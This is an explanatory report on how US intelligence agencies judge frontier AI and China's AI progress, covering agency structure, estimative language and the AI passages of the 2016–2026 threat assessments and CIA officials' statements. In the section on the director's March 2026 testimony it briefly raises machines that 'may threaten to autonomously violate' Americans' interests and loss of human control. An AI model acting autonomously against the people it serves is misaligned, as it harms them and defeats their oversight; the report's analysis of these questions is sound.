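# How US intelligence agencies assess frontier AI and foreign AI programs

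## Which US agencies judge foreign AI, and what do they write for whom?

The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government organizations that collect and analyze intelligence, among them the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Part of their job is to tell the president, Congress and, in much less detail, the public how far other countries have come in technologies that matter to American security. These now include artificial intelligence, and the agencies regard China as the strongest US competitor in that field. Most of what they write about it stays secret. An outsider can read an annual report to Congress, officials' testimony and speeches, the rules that analysts work under and what reaches the press, but has to infer the rest.

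Much of the interest is in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a foreign lab can make real progress, matching the best American model of a year ago, and still be no closer to the frontier than before. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as humans across all cognitive tasks, so a model that writes excellent software but fails at some other kind of mental work does not qualify. Companies and commentators often use the term for less capable systems. A report that a foreign lab is "near AGI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the lab's staff, the source and the analyst each had in mind.

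Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the peak operations per second of each chip, the share of that peak the lab achieves, and the length of the training run in seconds. For example, with invented figures, a lab that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days at 40 percent of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each would use about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An analyst who overestimates both the chips and the days by a factor of two gets four times the true figure. Even an accurate estimate doesn't establish how capable the model is, because a lab with better algorithms can get a stronger model from the same number of operations.

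### The agencies

For most of the intelligence community's history, the head of the CIA also led the other agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, that role passed to a new official, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), according to AllGov's reference page *Office of the Director of National Intelligence*. The director's office, ODNI, coordinates the agencies, most of which belong to cabinet departments with their own priorities. ODNI's *Leadership* page lists the current director, Jay Clayton, as head of the intelligence community and the president's principal adviser on intelligence.

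Inside ODNI, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes analysis on behalf of all the agencies. According to ODNI, a deputy director, Trent Maul, leads the council and the president's daily intelligence summary, and manages the process that sets priorities for the whole intelligence community. A White House request for the agencies to put more effort into watching Chinese AI labs would probably go through that process. Two other parts of ODNI may be less involved in judging foreign AI than their titles suggest. The Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies supports investment security, the administration's commercial policy and the agencies' own technology needs. The community's chief AI officer, Alli Curran, chairs a council of the agencies' chief AI officers and helps plan the community's science, though Curran's work also covers "strategic technology competition".

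Five other parts of the IC have an obvious claim on foreign AI:

- The CIA recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis that draws on every kind of intelligence.
- The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems. In September 2023 it announced an Artificial Intelligence Security Center.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries, and so has reason to ask what their armed forces do with AI. It has thousands of analysts.
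- The Energy Department's intelligence office can call on scientists at the national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research is small and writes mainly for diplomats.

ODNI does not explain on its public pages how these agencies divide the work on foreign AI. Judging by their missions, the NSA and CIA probably supply most of the secret information about foreign labs, and the CIA, DIA and NIC probably write most of the analysis.

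The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had three chiefs in the summer of 2026, according to a New York Times account relayed in Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard stepped down in June, Bill Pulte served as acting director, and Clayton took over in August, wanting to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. Clayton has also been trying to undo deep staff cuts, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

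In October, President Trump gave Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a second job leading an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said in his announcement that the task force's aim was to ensure that the United States "continue to lead the world" in AI development (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar*, 2026). In practice, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026), the task force has concentrated on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

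This arrangement is in tension with the intelligence community's own rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, forbids analysts to shape a judgment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy. The official who oversees the community's judgments of China's progress now also leads a policy body whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead. A report that China is close would help anyone asking for urgent measures and embarrass anyone claiming success, so there could be pressure in either direction. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The 2026 threat assessment came out more than six months before the appointment, so the 2027 edition will be the first real opportunity to look for an effect.

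### What they write, and who reads it

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is the product outsiders can read. Congress requires it under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The NIC prepares it with all the agencies, and the DNI presents it in public. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains the opening statement from the most recent Senate hearing, on March 18. The directors of the CIA, DIA, FBI and NSA appeared alongside Gabbard at that hearing.

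ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers subjects ranging from drug cartels to nuclear weapons, and AI takes up parts of two pages. It concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year" but looks further ahead on some of them, with a missile forecast that runs to 2035. Its foreword ends by offering policymakers additional information "in a classified setting".

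A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a more formal document on a narrower question. The agencies negotiate a common judgment, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent in the text. The readers are the president, senior officials and members of Congress with access to classified material. NIEs normally stay classified, and the public may not know that one exists, though the government has occasionally published an estimate's main conclusions. An NIE would be the natural place to assess whether China could reach AGI first.

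The President's Daily Brief (PDB) is a classified summary of the day's intelligence for the president and a few senior officials, the smallest readership of the three. A striking new report about a foreign lab could appear there within days, long before the agencies agreed on what it meant. The CIA has released old briefs, but only after several decades.

Outsiders cannot tell why the public assessment omits a judgment. If it contains no forecast of when China might build AGI, the agencies may have no such forecast, may have one in a classified estimate, or may disagree too much to issue a joint one. The assessment does show which judgments the agencies were willing to endorse collectively, and in what words. A classified product probably would not flatly contradict it, since members of the intelligence committees can read both, but that inference is weaker for a fast-moving subject. The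 agencies based the 2026 edition on information available on March 14, and a daily brief written in the autumn could reflect a very different situation.

### "Likely" and "almost certainly"

Intelligence analysts express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary called estimative language. In Directive 203, ODNI defines two parallel series of terms and assigns the same percentages to both.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
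|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive discourages analysts from mixing the two series, and a product that mixes them must include a note explaining that the terms are equivalent. The 2026 threat assessment uses both "likely" and "probably", which mean the same thing under the directive.

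An agency might write, for example, that "Lab X will likely release a model equal to the best American models within a year." The word "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, which leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that Lab X fails. "Almost certainly" would lower the chance of failure to between 1 and 5 percent. In ordinary conversation both versions sound like a yes, but they could support different decisions by a president. A costly policy that helps only if Lab X is still behind in a year may be worth keeping if the judgment says "likely," but is very hard to justify if it says "almost certainly."

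The event being forecast can still be vague, however, even when its likelihood is given as a percentage. "Equal to the best American models" could refer to today's models or those a year from now, and to models on sale or those American companies have kept in-house. Two analysts who both write "likely" may therefore be forecasting different things. Directive 203 asks analysts to be as clear as they can about an outcome's nature and timing as well as its likelihood. For AI, the nature and timing are probably harder to state clearly than the likelihood.

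An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the probability of the event. It depends on the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the soundness of the reasoning and the analyst's grasp of the topic. One can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two chess players might also give each an even chance, but with low confidence, and a single fact about their records could change the estimate substantially. Similarly, "likely" might rest on years of good reporting from inside Lab X, or on one source of unknown reliability and an assumption about how many chips the lab owns.

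ODNI therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The invented judgment would need a second sentence for its confidence level: "We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on a single source." The two scales are still partly linked. An extreme probability should rest on strong evidence, so it would be odd to call something almost certain with low confidence. The directive doesn't define the usual levels of high, moderate and low confidence, and agencies have disagreed about the criteria, so "moderate confidence" from the CIA may not mean exactly what it means from the DIA.

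Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework and that most analysts simply write "likely" or "unlikely". The same writer complains that the scale demands a precision of five percentage points, which seems overstated, since the band for "likely" is 25 points wide. The account of how analysts work is still worth taking seriously, even though it comes from one person. It suggests that the official meaning of "likely", 55 to 80 percent, is only a rough guide to what a particular analyst meant.

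On AI, the public reader often lacks even that much. The 2026 assessment's passage on AI has no estimative language, confidence levels or recorded dissents. Estimative language is common elsewhere in the assessment, which puts al-Qaeda's membership, for instance, at "probably" between 15,000 and 28,000. But ODNI states flatly that China is "the most capable competitor" in AI and that it "aims to displace" the United States as global leader by 2030. The agencies may consider both points beyond serious dispute. They may equally have omitted qualifiers to suit a general audience, since Directive 203 lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose.

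### Intent, capability and comparison

Those two statements about China are also different kinds of judgment. The statement that China aims to lead by 2030 is a judgment of intent, meaning what a rival wants or plans to do. The statement that China is the most capable competitor is a comparison that ranks it ahead of other challengers but doesn't say how far it is behind the United States. Neither is a judgment of capability, which would describe what Chinese labs can build.

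The agencies separate intent from capability more carefully when they write about weapons. The 2026 assessment judged that, before that year's war, Iran had space-launch vehicles it could use to develop a viable intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so". A reader can accept that Iran had this capability while doubting that it would decide to build the missile.

With AI, it is easy to mistake evidence of intent for evidence of capability, and the reverse. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. This is good evidence of ambition but very weak evidence that China can achieve it. Similarly, a company that builds an enormous data center has acquired the means to train larger models, but it may want the chips mainly to serve existing products to more customers. The building alone does not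 show that anyone there is trying to reach AGI.

Comparing a rival's capabilities with one's own, which analysts call a net assessment, is also difficult because it requires knowledge of both sides. Even if the agencies knew exactly what the best Chinese model could do, they would still need to know what the best American models could do, including those that companies had not released. The government has its own records on American missiles, but much of the information about American frontier AI is held by private companies. One of the government bodies that tests these companies' models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is outside the intelligence community.

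## What have the annual threat assessments said about AI and China?

In the public threat assessments from 2023 to 2026, the agencies describe what China wants from AI and some of what it does with it, but do not estimate how far China's best models are behind the best American ones. Of these four assessments, only the 2026 one has a separate section on AI, and the agencies wrote less about Chinese AI in that section than they had in 2025.

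### 2016: AI as a weak point

The *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2016) was an early edition, possibly the first, to single out AI. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, submitted it to the Senate Armed Services Committee that February. SoS-VO's *Cybersecurity America's Greatest Threat*, a short summary for security researchers, lists AI, the Internet of Things and virtual reality among the assessment's technologies of special interest.

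Clapper worried that AI would prove unreliable. According to The Next Web (2016), he expected adversaries to become increasingly able to disrupt or deceive AI systems without people being able to tell what had happened. The stock market, which relies on algorithmic trading, had already shown problems of this kind, and Clapper saw particular dangers for critical infrastructure and national security networks. A country that relies on brittle software to run its power grid is vulnerable even if its AI is the best in the world.

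### 2023 and 2024: AI among other technologies

The four most recent editions differ in where AI appears and in whether the agencies attach estimative language to their statements about Chinese AI.

| Edition | Main places where AI appears | Probability words about Chinese AI there |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Developments in Technology"; one sentence in the China chapter | none |
| 2024 | "Disruptive Technology"; four parts of the China chapter; the foreword | none |
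| 2025 | the technology and influence parts of the China chapter; the Russia chapter | "almost certainly", "probably", "likely" |
| 2026 | its own section; the foreword; a passage on future warfare; the China overview | none in the AI section, "likely" in the China overview |

ODNI (2023) published the 2023 edition on March 8, using information available to the agencies as of January 18, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The technology section does not mention chatbots or generative AI. In that section, ODNI warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms for them. It also judged that combinations of technologies were "likely" to produce breakthroughs that nobody could foresee by studying one field at a time.

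The China chapter has one sentence on AI, at the end of the part on influence operations. ODNI wrote that China was rapidly expanding and improving its AI and data analytics, "which could expand beyond domestic use". This means China's capability was improving, but it doesn't establish whether China was far behind the leader or about to overtake it.

The same edition comes closest to a measured comparison. According to ODNI, as of June 2022 China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128. China might also have had two exascale machines, which perform at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, though Beijing had not acknowledged them and nobody had independently tested them. These numbers are poor evidence about AI, because a count gives the weakest machine on the list the same weight as the strongest, and companies often train their largest models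 in data centers that they never enter in such rankings. Still, a reader could check the count, and the technology passages in the next three editions don't compare Chinese and American computing power.

ODNI (2024) discussed AI in much of the China chapter of the next edition, published on March 11, 2024. ODNI reported that AI was one of five technologies Beijing had prioritized, and that a state-owned enterprise had signaled it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI and advanced chips. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. Chinese influence operators were experimenting with generative AI. ODNI also reused the 2023 sentence about rapidly improving AI and data analytics, but replaced the remark about use beyond China's borders with "for intelligence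 operations".

A separate section on disruptive technology was more dramatic. ODNI wrote that AI was entering its "industrial age", with potentially huge economic effects "for both winners and followers". The possible harms included deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. The section's longest item on Chinese AI was about drug discovery, which Chinese researchers had called "revolutionary". The section did not describe the state of China's general-purpose models in early 2024.

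In the section's one firm comparison, ODNI described Chinese companies as "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. It repeated the sentence word for word in 2025. This claim is more useful than a general ranking because it names the tasks. But these are mostly jobs for specialized systems, so a country could lead in them and still be well behind in frontier AI.

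### 2025: one paragraph in the China chapter

ODNI organized the 2025 edition by actor, starting with drug traffickers and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The edition has no technology section, and its foreword does not mention AI. The agencies put most of their discussion of Chinese AI in one paragraph of about 115 words.

That paragraph uses estimative language for two judgments about intent. China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and the PLA "probably" planned to use large language models to deceive, create fake news, imitate people online and "enable attack networks". The statements about what China could already do, such as the one about world leadership in surveillance, have no qualifier.

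Hedging about the PLA makes sense because armies keep their plans secret, whereas surveillance companies sell their products openly. Hedging about the strategy is odder, because the Chinese government had published its 2030 goal in 2017. Perhaps the analysts meant the hedge to apply to the claim that the strategy was truly "multifaceted" and "national-level", or they may have hedged out of habit.

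ODNI also noted a "boom in generative AI", with a large number of new Chinese models, but did not name any of them or assess how good they were. It left out even R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose release had set off a steep fall in American chip stocks in January 2025. The agencies used information up to March 18 of that year.

In the China chapter, ODNI also reports that pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up division among Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion. The agencies judged that Beijing was "likely" to feel emboldened to run such campaigns more often, particularly as it used AI to improve them and avoid detection.

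The agencies were more specific about chips than about AI models. In 2023 ODNI judged that Western export controls were pushing China toward older, less capable chips. In 2024 it reported Chinese progress at the 7-nanometer level (smaller numbers denote more advanced generations of chips). It added that China would struggle to make cutting-edge chips well and in volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In 2025 ODNI used similar wording and added that Chinese researchers were exploring ways to reach 3 nanometers with older equipment.

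These are capability judgments, because they state what China can make, what it can't yet make in quantity, and why. But they bear on AI only indirectly. Both the 2024 and 2025 passages concern chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining, and neither gives the number or quality of the chips that Chinese labs had for training models.

The Russia chapter shows that the agencies will publicly describe a country's technological gap when they choose to. Russian manufacturers had mastered chips only down to 65 nanometers and hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometer ones by 2030, which ODNI called "significantly behind global leaders". The assessment includes no comparable statement about Chinese AI models.

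### The 2026 AI section, claim by claim

The 2026 edition has a section of about 370 words on AI in a chapter called "Technological Challenges". The chapter also covers quantum computing and comes second, after threats to the homeland and before military, cyber and nuclear threats.

The case for reading that position as a ranking is weak. In the 2026 foreword, ODNI explains the order only as the homeland first, then everything else by type of threat and by region. The homeland chapter has its own list of "top concerns" for the coming year, from organized crime to weapons of mass destruction, and AI isn't on it. Clapper's 2016 edition, which put "Cyber and Technology" first, included a note that the order of topics did not necessarily show their importance. The security technologist Bruce Schneier responded in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (2016) that it does. ODNI kept the note in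 2023 and 2024, then dropped it.

The table sorts the section's main claims into intent, capability and comparison. Some do not fit any of the three.

| Claim in the 2026 AI section | Kind | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "a defining technology for the 21st century" | judgment of importance | any measure of importance |
| Humans must keep control of the machines and of how people use AI | recommendation | who might lose control, and how |
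| Global leadership gives the United States "first-mover advantage" | comparison | the size of the lead and how long the advantage lasts |
| Other powers' "robust progress" is challenging US advantages | capability and comparison | which powers, and progress at what |
| Militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions | capability | which militaries, wars and systems |
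| Advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI, and the United States and China both want to make them at home | technical background and intent | what chips China can make |
| The US lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries | comparison and intent | evidence for the motive |
| China is the most capable competitor | comparison | the distance to the United States, and to whoever is third |
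| China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030 | intent | the chance of success, and what "leader" means |
| China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad | capability | numbers of users and quality of the models |

Only two sentences, totaling fewer than 50 words, deal specifically with Chinese AI. The rest of the section is mostly a general introduction to the technology and its uses, including a definition of generative AI and the observation that global interest in it "shows no signs of slowing".

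The section comes closest to describing China's capabilities in its claim about adoption. ODNI credits China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships for its success in spreading AI. It does not mention computing power there, although it explains in the preceding paragraph that the largest models depend on advanced chips. One could infer that the agencies see chips as China's weak point, as they did in 2024 and 2025, but they don't say so in the 2026 AI section. Adoption also doesn't show how close China is to the frontier, since hundreds of millions of people could use Chinese AI every day even if the best Chinese model were a year behind the best American one.

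ODNI asserts that leadership in AI brings a first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching a field before others do, but does not explain how. Being first may bring little benefit if other labs can match a new model within months and at lower cost, but a small lead could grow into a large one if a strong model helps its owner build the next one faster. The section is much more alarming to readers who expect the second outcome, and ODNI gives no reason to favor either view. The agencies use the same phrase about quantum computing on the next page, so they may not have meant anything specific to AI by it.

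The sentence on recent conflicts is similarly hard to use as evidence about China. ODNI calls the use of AI in targeting "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare" but does not identify the armies involved, which could be American or allied ones. Three pages later, a heading in the military section begins "The fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The two statements are compatible, since armies can change their tools without changing their principles. But the two sections give different impressions of how much AI matters in war, which suggests that different people drafted them.

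The passages on human control give advice, whereas intelligence analysts normally describe threats and leave the advice to others. ODNI writes that "it is essential" that humans keep control. At the end of the paragraph on military and intelligence uses, it also calls for "careful human engineering" to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys such systems broadly. The section shows that the agencies consider the problem serious, but it gives no incident, forecast or estimate of how likely a loss of control is that would help a reader judge how serious.

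### From "almost certainly" to "aims"

ODNI described China's 2030 AI goal with less hedging in its 2026 assessment than in its 2025 one. In 2025 it wrote that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to displace the United States. In 2026 it wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

In the 2025 sentence, "almost certainly" (95 to 99 percent) refers to the likelihood that China has a strategy to overtake the United States. The sentence gives no probability that the strategy will work. The agencies could have put that at 5 percent or 60 percent, and the sentence would have been equally true.

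Both the 2025 and 2026 versions describe China's goal, but neither estimates its chance of success. Dropping "almost certainly" in 2026 made the claim that China has this goal a little firmer, but that claim was hardly in doubt. The change is therefore poor evidence that the agencies became more or less worried about Chinese AI between March 2025 and March 2026. At least one other claim became less firm. A war over Taiwan "would disrupt" American access to semiconductor technology in the 2025 edition, but "may disrupt" it in the 2026 edition.

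The goal also changed slightly, from "most influential AI power" to "global AI leader". A country could become the most influential by exporting cheap, adequate models and persuading other governments to adopt its rules, without building the best model. "Leader" could mean that kind of influence or having the most advanced technology. Neither edition defines its term, so people might disagree at the end of 2030 about whether China had reached its goal.

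The agencies have made fuller judgments about China's space technology than about its AI. In 2023 ODNI judged that China "probably" would be world-class in nearly every area of space technology by 2030, and it repeated the forecast in 2024. "World-class" is vague, but the forecast includes a standard, a date and a probability. It could be checked by 2025, when ODNI reported that China had achieved world-class status in all but a few space technologies, five years before the forecast date. The agencies' passages on AI contain no comparable forecast, such as "China probably will have models equal to the best American ones by 2030".

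The 2026 edition uses an estimative word about Chinese AI only once, in its overview of China rather than its AI section. ODNI judges there that Beijing "will likely continue" trying to keep the United States dependent on it for goods such as critical minerals, while working faster to reduce its own dependence on the United States in areas "such as semiconductors and AI". This is another judgment about policy, but it implies that in March 2026 the agencies thought China still relied on the United States for some of its AI. This is the closest the edition comes to describing the gap between the two countries.

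### What the 2026 edition leaves out

A search of all 34 pages of the 2026 edition, including the parts on Asia and on cyber threats, turns up none of the following:

- AGI or superintelligence, by name or by description.
- An estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI, whether in months, in training compute or in test results.
- A date for any future AI capability. The only year in the AI section is 2030, the deadline for China's ambition.
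- The name of a Chinese AI lab or model.
- The level of chips that Chinese factories can produce, which appeared in 2024 and 2025.
- The PLA's plans for AI or the use of AI in Chinese influence campaigns, both of which appeared in 2025.

The section on cyber threats covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups but does not mention AI. The AI section links the two only in a brief remark that the technology could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations".

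The agencies give numbers and dates elsewhere in the same document, so the fact that it is short and public may not fully explain these gaps. ODNI projects, for example, that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The comparison is not entirely fair, because missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities.

Quantum computing is a fairer comparison, since its most important form does not exist yet either. ODNI states that no country has built a quantum computer able to break current encryption, explains what such a machine would do, and calls the timeframe for the transition to quantum computing "unclear" because of several engineering problems. The agencies could have written a similar paragraph about AGI, defining it, stating whether anyone had it, and admitting that they could not predict when it would arrive. That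 would have committed them to very little. They may not have considered AGI a useful category, or may have been unable to agree on a definition.

### What the director told Congress in March 2026

The spoken version of the assessment can differ from the written one. Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 edition to the Senate intelligence committee on March 18 and to the House committee on March 19. She told both committees that her statements conveyed the agencies' assessments, not her personal views.

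Gabbard described China to senators as the most capable competitor in AI but did not mention the 2030 goal (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). A day later, she told the House committee that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The agencies are unlikely to have changed their minds overnight, and the written assessment before both committees contained the goal, which suggests that a single missing phrase means little.

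Gabbard's spoken remarks about human control of AI were stronger and more vivid than the written section. She told both committees about "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" in all domains. The agencies' probability scale does not include "may", so the phrase identifies a possible danger without indicating how likely it is. She also told both committees that adopting AI at scale "poses serious risks", while the written section describes adoption at scale as something China does well.

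The spoken statements also connected AI to cyber threats, which the written section on cyber had not done. Gabbard told the senators that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" those threats, and that both attackers and defenders will use AI tools to work faster and more effectively. The word "likely" assigns a probability to a forecast about AI itself, which the written AI section never does. The forecast is still vague because it gives no date or measure of acceleration.

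To support this point, Gabbard gave an example that does not appear in the written assessment. In August 2025, "cyber actors" used an AI tool to steal data and extort organizations internationally. The targets included government bodies, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions. The House statement has the same example in almost the same words. Gabbard did not name the attackers or the tool, give the number of victims or the amount of money involved, or connect the case to China or any other state.

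The description closely matches a case that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that same month. A criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organizations. If Gabbard meant that case, Anthropic had already made public the only specific incident of AI misuse in her testimony.

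## What has the CIA said about Chinese AI and AGI?

The CIA's two most senior officials have said a little more about the AI race than the annual threat assessments do. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in July 2025 that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. In December 2026 Director John Ratcliffe said the United States led on the strongest models but acknowledged that China had closed some of the gap. Neither gave the size of the gap in months, a date or a probability. Both speak for an administration with its own AI policy to promote, so their remarks are weak evidence of what the agency's analysts believe.

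There are few other sources. The CIA's *News and Stories* page lists 41 speeches and transcripts, but none between September 2024, when then-director William Burns appeared with the head of British foreign intelligence, and June 2026, when Ratcliffe gave a speech.

### Who follows foreign technology inside the CIA

In October 2021 Burns set up the China Mission Center and the Transnational and Technology Mission Center. A mission center is a group assigned to one region or subject, made up of analysts, technical staff and the officers who recruit foreign sources. The technology center's original brief included emerging technology, economic security, climate change and global health.

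The CIA has also had a Directorate of Science and Technology since the 1960s, and in 1999 it helped found In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in startups whose products intelligence agencies might use. The CIA does not publicly explain how these four bodies share the work on Chinese AI, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from their main jobs.

| Body | Main job | What it could add to a judgment of a Chinese lab | What it probably can't supply alone |
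|---|---|---|---|
| China Mission Center | spying on China and analyzing it | sources near the lab, and knowledge of which officials back it | a check on technical claims |
| Transnational and Technology Mission Center | technology and other cross-border issues | a view on whether a claimed result is plausible and how it compares with work elsewhere | sources inside China |
| Directorate of Science and Technology | research, and equipment for collecting intelligence | ways to collect data on a lab or data center, and scientists who can interpret it | the lab's intentions |
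| In-Q-Tel | investing in startups | early knowledge of what American companies can build | secret information about China |

A report that a Chinese lab had nearly reached AGI would concern both mission centers. A China specialist might know that the lab's founder exaggerates to win state funding, while a machine learning specialist might notice that the lab's test results don't support the claim. Either could seriously misjudge the report without the other, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on how well the two centers work together, which outsiders can't observe.

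Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, described a further reorganization without mentioning either mission center. He had turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which runs cybersecurity and data infrastructure. It does not handle offensive cyber operations or open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can obtain legally. He had also made the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which he called the CIA's "sword", a mission center in its own right. He did not say which office now handles open-source intelligence. The choice of office matters more for AI than for missiles, because Chinese labs publish research papers and often the models themselves.

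Ratcliffe also announced an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which gives companies a single point of contact at the CIA. He presented it as a way to buy technology faster. It could also help analysts learn what American labs have built but not released, which they would need to know to judge how far behind China is. He did not suggest in the speech that the CIA uses it that way.

### Ellis on AGI

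Ellis discussed AGI in an interview with The Washington Times (2025), published on July 30, a week after the White House released its AI Action Plan. The newspaper used the strict definition of AGI, but Ellis did not define the term in his quoted remarks, so he may have meant something looser.

Ellis said only that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive, which is compatible with expecting it between 2028 and 2045 or with having no view at all. He did not use the agencies' probability scale or predict whether an American or a Chinese lab would reach AGI first.

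He was firmer about the stakes. He said AGI could be "a true game changer, if it emerges", and would reshape the intelligence business and national security. He expected it to matter particularly for cyber attack and defense and for drone warfare. The CIA's preparations for AGI don't show that it expects AGI soon, because an agency can sensibly prepare for something it considers unlikely if the consequences are large enough.

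Ellis said the agency was taking "a very broad look" at different technical approaches. He said the Directorate of Science and Technology, CIA Labs (an in-house research organization) and In-Q-Tel were taking part, but refused to say what they were studying. According to the article, Chinese researchers are building larger language models and also trying some unusual approaches, such as brain-computer interfaces for people with no medical need for them and putting powerful AI into robots. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say there is a pilot program in Wuhan.

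Ellis did not confirm any of this, and the statement that China is "racing toward AGI" is the newspaper's own. Still, an agency that wants to avoid technological surprise seems right to look broadly, because analysts who watched only large language models could miss a rival who succeeded by another method.

In the most useful part of the interview, Ellis admitted that the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough, and said that President Trump and Ratcliffe wanted a cultural shift to correct this. The newspaper paraphrased the remark, so it is hard to know how strongly Ellis put it. As reported, the remark is about monitoring, which suggests that the agencies had collected too little information. It doesn't address how well they reasoned from what they had.

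Ellis's admission is more credible than a boast would be, because officials rarely volunteer that their own agencies have fallen short. But Ellis had joined the CIA that year with the new administration, and new leaders often have reason to criticize what came before. The public record doesn't show whether collection has improved since then.

Former officials made a related complaint to the House Intelligence Committee a year later. They said US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They were talking about protecting American companies, whereas Ellis was talking about watching foreign ones, but failing to prevent theft makes foreign companies harder to watch. A Chinese lab that stole an American training method could improve suddenly, without doing the research that might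 have warned an analyst.

Ellis also described AI as a race with China to "build, protect [and] govern AI faster" and said the president's Action Plan would help the United States win it. Under Directive 203, an analyst could not write that in an assessment.

Ellis wants everyone at the CIA to use AI models in their daily work, including on classified networks. By April 2026 the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Daily use probably makes analysts better judges of foreign models, because someone who has caught a model inventing facts will be less easily impressed by a polished demonstration from a Chinese lab. But using a model doesn't reveal how many chips its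 makers needed or what they will be able to build next.

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

Ratcliffe gave the June 30 speech at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company. He said emerging technologies had been "right up there with China" as his top priority since he became director. That is the only mention of China in the prepared text. He warned that adversaries were trying to steal American advances, but did not discuss any Chinese lab, model or plan, or mention AGI.

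News reports focused on Ratcliffe's comparison of frontier AI models to nuclear weapons. He said he and many of the president's national security and economic advisers had discussed how it "would not be misplaced" to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* quotes nearly the same words from the speech as he delivered it.

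Ratcliffe's statement falls well short of a finding by CIA analysts. He attributed the idea to discussions with policy advisers, hedged it with a double negative, and then said he could not predict how fast AI would advance or how far it would go.

Ratcliffe also left the meaning of the comparison open. Thanh Hà, in *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*, took it as a defense of the Trump administration's policy of controlling the release of the most powerful models. Ratcliffe's prepared text doesn't argue this, but the reading is understandable because anyone who accepts the comparison will probably want governments to control who gets the technology. When he repeated the comparison in December, he instead explained it by citing the strategic advantage that nuclear weapons had given the United States for decades.

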